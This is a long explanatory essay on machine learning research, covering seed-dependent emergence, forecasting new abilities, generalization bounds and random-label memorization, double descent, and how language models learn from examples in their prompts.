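Researchers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. But training involves chance, since a number called the random seed determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues asked whether some apparent jumps in ability come from looking at a single training run of each size.

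In one study, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs increased gradually with model size. With only one run at each size, the results could show either steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

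Suppose that successful training runs score 90 percent and failed ones score 10 percent. If 40 percent of runs succeed at one model size and 60 percent at the next, the average score rises from 42 to 58. But the most common score rises from 10 to 90, and a researcher with one run of each size has a 36 percent chance of seeing that jump.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. In this respect the jumps were real, since a given model had either learned to handle longer numbers or it hadn't. Success also required at least three layers. Successful runs appeared abruptly at that depth, but most runs there still failed, so judging by the most common outcome alone would have put the minimum too high.

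Repeating this with full-sized language models would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took an existing Qwen model with 500 million parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the text, one group of models scored near zero and another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The models near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. With the same mixture, a model three times the size scored at least 25 percent every time. Part of an apparent jump in knowledge on such a test may therefore come from models learning the answer format.

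This complicates the use of pretraining loss as a guide to performance. Across the 80 runs, the loss on MMLU answers formed two clusters, but the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth one and so didn't reveal the split. Du and colleagues found that loss tracked performance much more closely, but they did not train dozens of models that differed only in their random seed. Nobody knows how strongly seeds affect the largest models, because companies don't train those models repeatedly with different seeds.

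### Can developers see an ability coming?

Researchers can often predict how well later models will do on a task if existing models already do somewhat better than chance. Prediction is harder when every existing model is still guessing. Snell and colleagues got some information from such models by fine-tuning them on examples of the task. This made the ability appear at a higher loss, and therefore in weaker models, than it would with prompting alone. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

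They described performance as flat up to a certain point and rising in a straight line after it:

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how fast performance then improves. Suppose that B is 25 percent, E is 2.2 and A is 50. A model with a loss of 2.4 scores 25 percent, one with a loss of 2.1 scores 30 percent, and one with a loss of 2.0 scores 35 percent. Snell and colleagues then fitted a formula for how E changes with D, the number of examples used in fine-tuning:

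E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Researchers estimate the constants k, α and C by fine-tuning the weaker models on different amounts of data. They then predict when an ordinary model will acquire the ability by reducing D to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues tried this on four tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, using publicly available models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their best estimates of E were within 0.1 of the true value. They could sometimes predict the change from models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach it.

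This gives useful but limited warning. The largest version of PaLM took about ten times as much computation as the 62-billion-parameter version, so the method might have missed the improvement on Word in Context. Snell and colleagues chose tests on which they already knew larger models improved, which let them check their predictions but is easier than forecasting something new. Someone also has to think of the ability and collect examples of it before the method can be used.

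The 2026 version of Zhao and colleagues' paper suggests that such forecasts should be probabilities. If an ability appears in 40 percent of training runs at a given model size, a developer who trains one model and doesn't find it might wrongly conclude that the size is too small, even though another model of the same size, trained on the same data, could have it. For a dangerous ability, the chance that it appears matters more than the typical result.

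### Why an ability arrives at all

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every jump, and the probability of each correct token rises smoothly as models grow, we would still need to know why it rises on tasks nobody trained the model to do.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues proposed that many abilities called emergent come from in-context learning combined with what a model remembers from training. As Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell summarize the argument in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and instruction tuning makes models better at following requests. One general skill could then explain progress on many tasks, including most of those Wei and colleagues plotted, since their prompts contained examples.

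GPT-3's results support this only in part. It needed examples in the prompt to remove stray punctuation from words, but it did most two-digit additions from an instruction alone, so for addition it must have relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Size would matter for addition too if larger models can learn tasks that are rarer in the training data, as in the experiment with invented tasks. And if Lu and colleagues are right, in-context learning still needs an explanation, because nobody set an objective for that either.

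Wei and colleagues borrowed the word "emergence" from physics. They cite *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and compare the sudden rise in scores to a phase transition. Water freezing is a familiar example. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, accepts the comparison and credits Wei and colleagues with making it rigorous.

Krakauer and colleagues disagree. They argue that in physics, emergence means that a system with very many parts has a simpler description that still predicts its behavior. For example, engineers can predict how a liquid will flow from a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. A phase transition can give rise to a new description of this kind, but a sharp rise in test scores doesn't show that one exists. To call a model's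 addition emergent in this sense, researchers would have to find a simpler description of what the network does when it adds, and show that this description predicts its answers.

Language models also differ from physical systems such as water in how their complex behaviour arises. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, and their collective behaviour comes from how they interact. Training a language model adjusts each of its parameters individually, using an enormous amount of text that people wrote. Krakauer and colleagues call systems like water "knowledge-out" and systems like language models "knowledge-in". When a complex ability appears in a language model, much of the complexity may have come from the text, which is why the contents of the training data matter so much.

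Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that many separate abilities add up to intelligence, which they define as using a few ideas to solve a wide range of problems. Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that people seldom meet this standard. In one classic experiment, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 participants found it without being told that the story was relevant. Kilov argues that experts mostly rely on a large store of specific patterns, which observers can mistake for a general principle. A model could likewise succeed at an unfamiliar task by adapting one of many narrow skills, and we could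 not tell from its test scores alone whether it had done this or grasped a general principle.

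## What does classical learning theory predict, and where does it stop?

A test score can show that a model handles new cases, but not why. In statistical learning theory, mathematicians try to prove in advance when a model will handle new cases. The theory was the dominant way of understanding machine learning from the mid-1980s, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a history posted on an online forum. The theory's main results are generalization bounds, which are upper limits on the gap between a model's error rate in training and its error rate on new cases. If a model gets 2 percent of its training examples wrong and the bound is 5 percentage points, it should get at most 7 percent of new cases wrong.

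### Counting the possible models

The simplest bound applies when training picks one model from a finite set H. Developers must fix this set before they see the data, and the n training examples must be independent draws from one source. If every answer is either right or wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|test error − training error| ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

Here |H| is the number of models in the set, and the test error is the expected error on new examples drawn from the same source. The small number δ allows for the chance that the training examples are unrepresentative.

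The derivation of the formula starts with a single model chosen without looking at the data. Its training error behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this share is more than ε away from its true value is at most 2e^(−2nε²). But training selects a model because it does well on the training examples, and it may have done well by luck. If a thousand people each predict ten coin tosses, someone will probably get all ten right. The proof accounts for this luck by adding up the probability, for each model in the set, that its training error is off by more than ε. The sum is at most |H| × 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this limit equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

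Because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, it stays small even when there are many models to choose from. With 50,000 examples and a δ of 5 percent, it is 0.6 percentage points for one model, 1.3 for a million models and 1.8 for a trillion. Neural networks exceed these numbers enormously. A network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each takes up 52.8 million bits, so there are 2^52,800,000 possible networks. The natural logarithm of that number is about 36.6 million, and the bound becomes

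√(36.6 million / 100,000) ≈ 19

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a limit of 19 rules nothing out. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Lowering the bound to 0.1, or 10 percentage points, would take about 1.8 billion examples.

These figures come from a version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as ships and cats, with 50,000 pictures for training. After training, the network can correctly classify all of the training pictures and about 89 percent of new ones. The true gap is therefore about 11 percentage points, while the bound is 1,900.

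Theorists had more refined measures than a simple count. The VC dimension of a set of models is the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in the set can match random labels. By these measures, too, neural networks looked far too flexible to generalize. In 2015 many theorists still hoped to find a measure by which the networks were simple.

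### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, reported an experiment that undermined this hope. They trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 in the normal way. Then they trained them again after replacing the label of every training picture with a random one, so that a picture of a ship might count as a cat. These are the results for Inception without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

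| Labels in training | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorized all the random training labels, with the same settings and without taking very much longer. It did no better than guessing on new pictures, because random labels have no pattern to learn. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a bigger version of Inception memorized 95 percent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. The CIFAR-10 networks even memorized labels for pictures made of random noise.

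The bound above depends only on the number of possible networks and the number of examples, and both are the same in the two rows of the table. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points. Any correct bound that depends only on these two numbers must allow for a gap that large, so it can't explain why the gap is only 14 points with true labels. Replacing the number of networks with VC dimension or Rademacher complexity doesn't help, because both depend on the networks' ability to fit arbitrary labels.

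*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it doesn't work to reply that training can only reach a small, simple part of the set of possible networks. If that were true, training could not have fit the random labels, and the training error would have stayed high.

The measures that developers take against overfitting don't explain the result either. Two common ones are penalizing large parameters and varying the training pictures by randomly cropping them. Using both raised Inception's accuracy on new pictures from 85.75 to 89.05 percent, so most of its ability to generalize must have come from something else.

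Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, but their error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had evidently learned the pattern that remained in the labels and memorized the random ones.

*The paper that killed deep learning theory* acknowledges that its title is exaggerated. The experiment rules out explanations based only on which networks are possible and on features of the training method that don't depend on the data. It leaves open explanations based on the particular network that training finds.

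### Overfitting and double descent

The experiment also conflicted with standard advice about model size. A model with too few parameters can't represent the pattern in the data, while one with too many may overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the training examples as well as the pattern. Textbooks therefore drew test error as a U-shaped curve that falls and then rises as models grow, and recommended a size near the bottom of the curve.

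In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve to larger models. They found that, in many kinds of model, test error rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit the training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. They called this pattern double descent.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose we estimate the temperature from some unreliable thermometers by multiplying each thermometer's reading by a fixed weight and adding the results. The weights, which are the model's parameters, are fitted to two training days. If several sets of weights fit both days exactly, we choose the set with the smallest sum of squares.

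| Day | Thermometer A | Thermometer B | Thermometer C | True temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training day 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Training day 2 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Test day | 11 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

| Thermometers used | Weights | Estimate for the test day | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.04 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| A and B | 3, −2 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| A, B and C | 0.23, 0.08, 0.69 | 10.8 | 0.8 |

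With one thermometer, no weight fits both training days, so we use the best compromise. With two, only one pair of weights fits both days, and those weights are large, so they magnify the thermometers' errors on the test day. With three, infinitely many sets of weights fit, and we can choose a set of small ones. The extra parameter reduces the error because it gives us a choice among exact fits, and preferring small weights is a sensible rule for choosing.

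Nakkiran, Boaz Barak (who gave the French mathematics example) and colleagues studied double descent in deep neural networks in a 2020 paper subtitled *Where Bigger Models and More Data Hurt*. More data could also hurt in the thermometer example. With a third training day, the model with three thermometers would usually have only one exact fit again, which would put it at the peak.

Double descent contradicts the textbook curve only if the number of parameters is a good measure of a model's complexity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that it isn't. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' non-neural-network experiments, including one with decision trees, which sort examples by a series of questions until each reaches an end point, or leaf. Belkin and colleagues had added parameters first by increasing the number of leaves on a single tree and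 then, when it could grow no further, by averaging the predictions of more and more trees. Neither way of adding parameters produces double descent alone. Test error began its second fall exactly where they switched from one to the other. By switching earlier or later, Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak.

In linear models like the thermometer example, the change is less obvious because we only add thermometers. But two training days can determine only two numbers, so the third thermometer gives the model a better set of readings to combine without increasing how much it fits to the data. Curth and colleagues propose counting the parameters that a model effectively uses when it makes a prediction. With this count, the double descent curves turn back into the traditional U. Curth and colleagues did not test neural networks, so it remains to be shown that double descent there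 also comes from miscounting parameters.

### A defence of the older theory

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University thinks that theorists have exaggerated the mystery. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that double descent and the fitting of random labels are both consistent with decades-old bounds, and that much simpler models show the same effects. He points out that Opper and colleagues had described double descent by 1989.

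One of his examples is a polynomial, a sum of powers of x with adjustable coefficients. With powers up to 150, it can pass through almost any set of points, including pure noise. Wilson adds a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the power:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j × w_j², with γ > 1

Here w_j is the coefficient of the j-th power of x. If γ is 2, the penalty for a coefficient of a given size is 512 times as large on the tenth power as on the first. When the data lie on a straight line, the best solution is a straight line, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. The polynomial can memorize noise and still generalize from simple data. Wilson calls a preference for some solutions that doesn't exclude any others a soft inductive bias.

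The same idea leads to a different bound. Instead of treating all models equally, we give each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof is nearly the same, but each model now gets a share of δ proportional to its weight. If all the models have the same weight, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|, and the bound matches the earlier one except for a 2, which drops out because this version limits the error in only one direction. With unequal weights, the bound depends on which model training finds rather than on how many it could have found.

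A common choice gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If a trained network can be compressed into a file of C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. If a network trained on 50,000 pictures compresses to 8,000 bits, the bound on the gap is about 24 percentage points, however many parameters the network had before compression.

This bound can distinguish between the two rows of Zhang and colleagues' table. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels can reproduce them from the pictures, so its file must contain all the information in the labels. A random choice from ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so the file must be at least 166,000 bits long. The bound on the gap then exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, which is the right result for a network that has only memorized random labels. A network that has learned a real pattern may compress to a much smaller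 file.

Wilson cites earlier work that used bounds of this kind to guarantee an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. This guarantee is useful, but researchers generally get such guarantees by changing the training to make the network easier to compress. The networks that developers normally use have weaker guarantees.

Wilson's argument shows that generalization by a very large network doesn't contradict learning theory. But it doesn't fully explain that generalization, because the bound is informative only after someone has trained and compressed the network, and the argument leaves open why training finds networks that compress well. Wilson suggests that among the parameter settings of a large network that fit the training data, those that generalize may greatly outnumber those that don't. He cites experiments in which researchers tried random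 parameter settings until one fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained normally. He says it is still an open question why larger networks seem to tend more strongly toward simple solutions.

### Bounds for language models

Language models usually have more data per parameter than the image networks in these experiments. GPT-3, for example, had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter. If those tokens were independent, and each parameter took 32 bits, the simplest bound on its error rate would be about 2.5. That bound is still vacuous, but it is much closer to 1 than Inception's bound of 19.

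The tokens are not independent, though, because each one depends on the text before it. The loss also has no upper limit, since a model that gives the correct token a probability close to zero has an enormous loss. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the first problem by treating each document, rather than each token, as one example. For the second, they mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing:

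new probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α / V

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,257 and an α of 1 percent, no token has a probability below about 1 in 5 million, which limits the loss.

There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model had to be extremely compressible. Lotfi and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 by adjusting a relatively small set of numbers that determined the changes to its 124 million parameters. They could then guarantee that its most probable next token would be wrong at most 96.41 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for guessing. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a large language model. But the compression damaged the model so badly that it often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for the same model trained normally was still vacuous.

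Using tokens as the examples gave much better results. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) used a mathematical result that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. The paper applied it to Meta's LLaMA2 models, compressed after training to about 2 bits per parameter, and measured their performance on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The resulting bounds guarantee that the model with 7 billion parameters would be wrong about the next token at most 47.5 percent of the time, and the model with 70 billion at most 58.26 percent. The larger model predicted the text better, but its file was so much bigger that its guarantee was weaker. These models write fluent text, so the bounds apply to models close to the ones people use.

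Lotfi and colleagues also checked whether such bounds reflect more than simple word statistics. A model that predicts each token only from the one before it had a bound of 10.5 bits per token, and using more of the preceding tokens in the same way made it worse. The smallest GPT-2 had a bound of 7.6 bits, so it must have captured longer patterns in a compact form.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the mathematics further. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is

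gap ≤ C ln V + S√C + √(2C) + q

C is the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens, S measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and q is the loss added by compression. The third term accounts for mixing in random guesses. For a typical model compressed to 3 bits per parameter, with a vocabulary of 50,000, Finzi and colleagues take C to be about 1/9 and both S and q to be about 0.1. The four terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to roughly 1.8.

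The training loss of such a model is around 2, so its expected loss is at most 3.8. A model would have a loss of 2 if it always gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7. A loss of 3.8 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 45, and random guessing to 1 in 50,000. The guarantee is therefore far from vacuous. But it is loose, because the true gap between training loss and expected loss is usually very small when a model trains on most of its text only once.

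Finzi and colleagues calculated the bound for models from the public Pythia family and found that it improved as the models grew, as did the real loss. They also estimated that the information a model takes in from its training data grows more slowly than the data does. If so, larger models should have smaller gaps when the amount of data grows in proportion. But this estimate relies on how the loss falls during training, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why it falls as it does.

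### Where the guarantees end

All of these bounds compare performance on the training data with performance on new data from the same source. The proofs need the source to be the same because they treat the training examples as a fair sample of the cases to come. The token bounds are even more restrictive. Lotfi and colleagues explain that their guarantee covers the passages in the training data, with only the next token drawn afresh, and doesn't extend to passages the model has never seen.

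We can also learn very little about rare tasks from a bound on average loss. Suppose that one token in a million in the training source belongs to a mathematics problem in French. If a model guessed these tokens at random, its loss on them would be about 11 instead of 2, but its average loss would rise by only 0.000009. Finzi and colleagues' bound allows a difference 200,000 times as large. If the source contained no such problems, failing at them would not raise the loss at all. Barak said that solving them was beyond what statistics can tell us, and he is right about bounds of this kind.

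Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show that even a perfect loss would not settle how a model behaves on unfamiliar prompts. Their example is an artificial language whose sentences consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Two rules define it:

1. The number of a's equals the number of b's.
2. An a never comes after a b.

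The prompt "abaa" already breaks the rule about order, so no continuation can make it a sentence of the language. A model given this prompt could still follow the rule about equal numbers by adding "bb", which makes three of each letter. Another model might stop immediately, or add more a's. Since no sentence in the language starts with "abaa", these models can make identical predictions on every sentence in the language and have exactly the same loss, no matter how much more data comes from the same source.

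Reizinger and colleagues trained a small language model on this language and tested it on prompts of eight letters that broke the rule about order. The model's completions had equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7 percent of the time, while an untrained model's never did. They then trained two more models with an extra objective, one with helpful examples of how to complete such prompts and the other with misleading ones. All three trained models reached the same minimal loss on real sentences, but they differed widely in how often they produced equal numbers of a's and b's on the unfamiliar prompts.

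The ordinary model's partial success can't have come from the loss alone, because the loss was the same for all three models. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive biases, which are tendencies in the network's design and training method that favour some ways of continuing over others. The experiment doesn't identify those biases. The model also failed more often than it succeeded, even though the language was far simpler than any that people speak.

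In real text, few prompts are impossible, but many are extremely rare. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for this case in a simplified mathematical setting. Given a model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt, they construct another that has almost the same loss but fails on prompts of this kind when they are long enough. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee in-context learning either.

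These results are about what could happen. In practice, models with equal loss often behave alike, as Du and colleagues' models did. Lotfi and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.98 between GPT-2's average accuracy on various tests and an estimate of the quantity their bound limits, but they tested only a few sizes of that one model. In both studies the models had similar designs and training, so they probably shared the same inductive biases. Even models this similar don't always behave alike, as Zhao and colleagues' runs with different random seeds showed.

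*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) notes that existing theoretical tools mostly concern new cases from the same source as the training data. To go further, one could assume that training favours simple solutions, as Wilson does, and that simple solutions tend to remain correct on unfamiliar cases. As some evidence for this, Lotfi and colleagues point out that language models prefer simple number sequences even without training on them. But the simplest rule for the training data may be wrong elsewhere. For example, stopping after "abaa" is arguably simpler than counting the letters. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, ordinary arithmetic would have been a compact way to extend what the models had learned to problems with zero, but none found it without examples.

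## How can a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt?

GPT-3 could rarely remove stray punctuation from words unless its prompt contained examples. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so whatever GPT-3 learned from the examples existed only in its internal activity while it processed that prompt. If models can learn this way, they may be able to do tasks that their training data never contained.

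Researchers have proposed that a model recognizes a task it already knows, that it fits a rule to the examples much as a training program would, or that it copies patterns from earlier in the text. The same model may do more than one of these.

### Recognizing a familiar task

Ordinary documents tend to keep to one subject and one form. A short biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that this ability also produces in-context learning. When a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this account, the model uses the examples to infer which pattern from its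 training to continue, and it already learned the nationalities in training.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence can add up. If the examples are independent, then

odds after n examples = odds before × rⁿ

Here r is how many times more probable each example is if the prompt demonstrates the task than if it doesn't. Suppose r is 50, and the odds that the prompt demonstrates the task are 1 to 99 before any examples.

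| Examples in prompt | Odds of the task | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 2 | 25 | 96% |
| 3 | 1,260 | 99.9% |

This explains why a handful of examples can be enough. Much rarer tasks need only slightly more examples. If a task starts with a probability of one in a million, three examples raise its odds to 0.125, and a fourth raises them to about 6. But if the model initially assigns the task zero probability, the odds stay at zero however many examples follow.

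A list of examples is also unusual text, since a biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model's predictions still become as accurate as possible with enough examples, provided that each example reveals more about the task than these jumps obscure. Their proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the task appears in the training data.

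They tested the theory on small models and an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents. Each document followed one of five "concepts", each a different set of probabilities for how the text continues. The models learned in context, and they did better with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when every training document followed the same concept, and when the prompts followed concepts that were not in the training data. So in this experiment, the models could recognize tasks but not learn new ones.

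Language models also probably do not update their predictions exactly as Bayes' rule requires. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's forecasts should not drift, on average, as it reads its own guesses. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models break this rule. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that the next film review is positive, and then invents that review. Its forecast for the following review might rise to 70 percent if the invented one was positive and fall to 45 percent if it was negative. The average is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45, or 60 percent, as the rule requires. A model whose average drifts away from 60 percent can at best be approximating Bayesian inference.

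### What happens when the examples are wrong

If examples only help a model to identify a task, a few mistakes in them shouldn't matter much. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions and six models, the smallest with 774 million parameters and the largest GPT-3. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct answers with random ones, so an enthusiastic review might be labelled "negative". For nearly all the models, scores fell by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

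Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the comparisons, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models chose a label in the usual way. The examples evidently helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were available. Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning a task means learning which answer goes with which input, language models "do not learn new tasks at test time".

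Later experiments contradict this conclusion. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) point out that Min and colleagues used only 16 examples and did not measure how confident the models were. They repeated the test with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, and recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct label. Meta's LLaMa-2-70B did worse on all nine tasks when the labels were random. The harm grew with the number of examples and was generally greater for larger models. Some large drops in the original study were also hidden in the averages, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of phrases from financial news.

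Reversing the labels is a harder test than randomizing them, because the examples consistently contradict what the model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive", and reversed the labels in five other tasks. They still scored answers by the usual meanings, so a model that learned the reversal would score below 50 percent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, not far from the 9.7 percent that a complete reversal would have produced. GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing.

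Lu and colleagues inferred that large models can override what they learned in training and that small ones can't. Kossen and colleagues dispute both claims. In their experiments, small models also changed their predictions, and large models remained less certain about reversed labels than about normal ones. More examples seemed unlikely to close this gap, because the models' performance had levelled off. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first, but made no difference once the prompt contained many examples.

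Two papers from late 2025 also disagree about small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't learn reversed labels, and cites earlier work in which even hundreds of examples were not enough. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with just over a billion parameters, learned reversed labels on tasks that involve understanding a text. The disagreement may come partly from different standards. Lu and colleagues required a score below chance on the original labels, whereas the second 2025 paper looked at whether scores on the reversed labels improved as examples were added.

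A defender of the recognition account could reply that reversal is also a familiar pattern, since people write sarcastically and invent codes. The model might then be recognizing the task "sort these reviews, but swap the answers". This is possible, but it makes the account hard to test, because almost any success could count as recognition unless someone specifies in advance which combinations of familiar tasks a model can recognize.

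### Fitting a rule while reading the prompt

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022) trained models from scratch on prompts made only of numbers. Each prompt contained example inputs and outputs of a linear function, which multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight and adds the results. The model then had to predict the output for a new input. After training, the models could do this for functions they had never seen, about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for the problem. Other models learned to do the same when the examples came from decision trees or small neural networks.

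One way to fit a linear function is gradient descent, the method behind the small parameter shifts in ordinary training. The error of a function with weights w on the examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

A step of gradient descent changes w in the direction that reduces this error fastest, by an amount that depends on a number η, the learning rate. If w starts at zero, one step gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

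w·x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate η of 0.2, the prediction for an input of 3 is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6. This is correct, since each output is twice its input. If the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same calculation gives 9, which is also correct. The learning rate did not change, so a model with fixed parameters could use this formula to learn either function from its prompt.

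Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that can carry out this calculation. Its distinctive operation, attention, lets each token take in information from earlier ones. The network computes a "query" vector for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" for each token it can draw on. It compares the query with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match. In a simplified version called linear attention, the result is

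Σ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ·query)

If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs multiplied by η, and the query is the new input, this is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

Training might not lead a network to do this, even if the network could. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) gave a hand-built example of how several ordinary transformer layers could perform one step of gradient descent. It also showed that trained transformers performed about as well as gradient descent, but it was unclear whether they used the same construction. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) settled this for a simpler case, a single layer of linear attention trained on random linear functions with ten inputs. The layer's predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent, even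 on inputs from a different range than those in training. Its parameters also matched those of a version built by hand, apart from differences that don't affect the output.

Deeper networks seem to use a more sophisticated method than a single step of gradient descent. One step worked in the example above partly because 0.2 was the right learning rate for those inputs. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same learning rate gives a prediction of 12 for an input of 3, when the answer is 6. A second-order method avoids this error by also using the curvature of the error function, which here means dividing Σ xᵢyᵢ by Σ xᵢ². This gives a weight of 20/10 = 2 and a prediction of 6. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a method of this kind rather than gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues had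 also found that networks with several layers correct for curvature.

It is much less clear whether any of this applies to language models. Garg and colleagues explicitly trained their networks to learn from examples, but nobody trained GPT-3 that way. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) questions whether findings from such networks apply to models trained on ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

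The formula adds up the examples, so their order can't affect the result, but order does affect language models. Kossen and colleagues gave models a series of examples with normal labels followed by an equal number with reversed labels, or the same two series in the opposite order. The models tended to follow whichever labels came last. A learner that took a separate gradient step for each example might also favour recent ones, so this result rules out only the simplest version of the gradient-descent account.

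### Copying what came next last time

Anthropic researchers proposed an explanation that starts from language models instead of regression problems. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. They found that some, called induction heads, complete repeated sequences. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more probable. For example, after the unfamiliar name "Marta Quillfeather" has appeared once, the head helps to predict "Quillfeather" the next time "Marta" appears.

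This takes at least two layers. In the first, a head records at each token which token came before it, so the record at "Quillfeather" shows that it followed "Marta". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Marta" searches for a token that followed "Marta", finds "Quillfeather" and copies it. The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training data.

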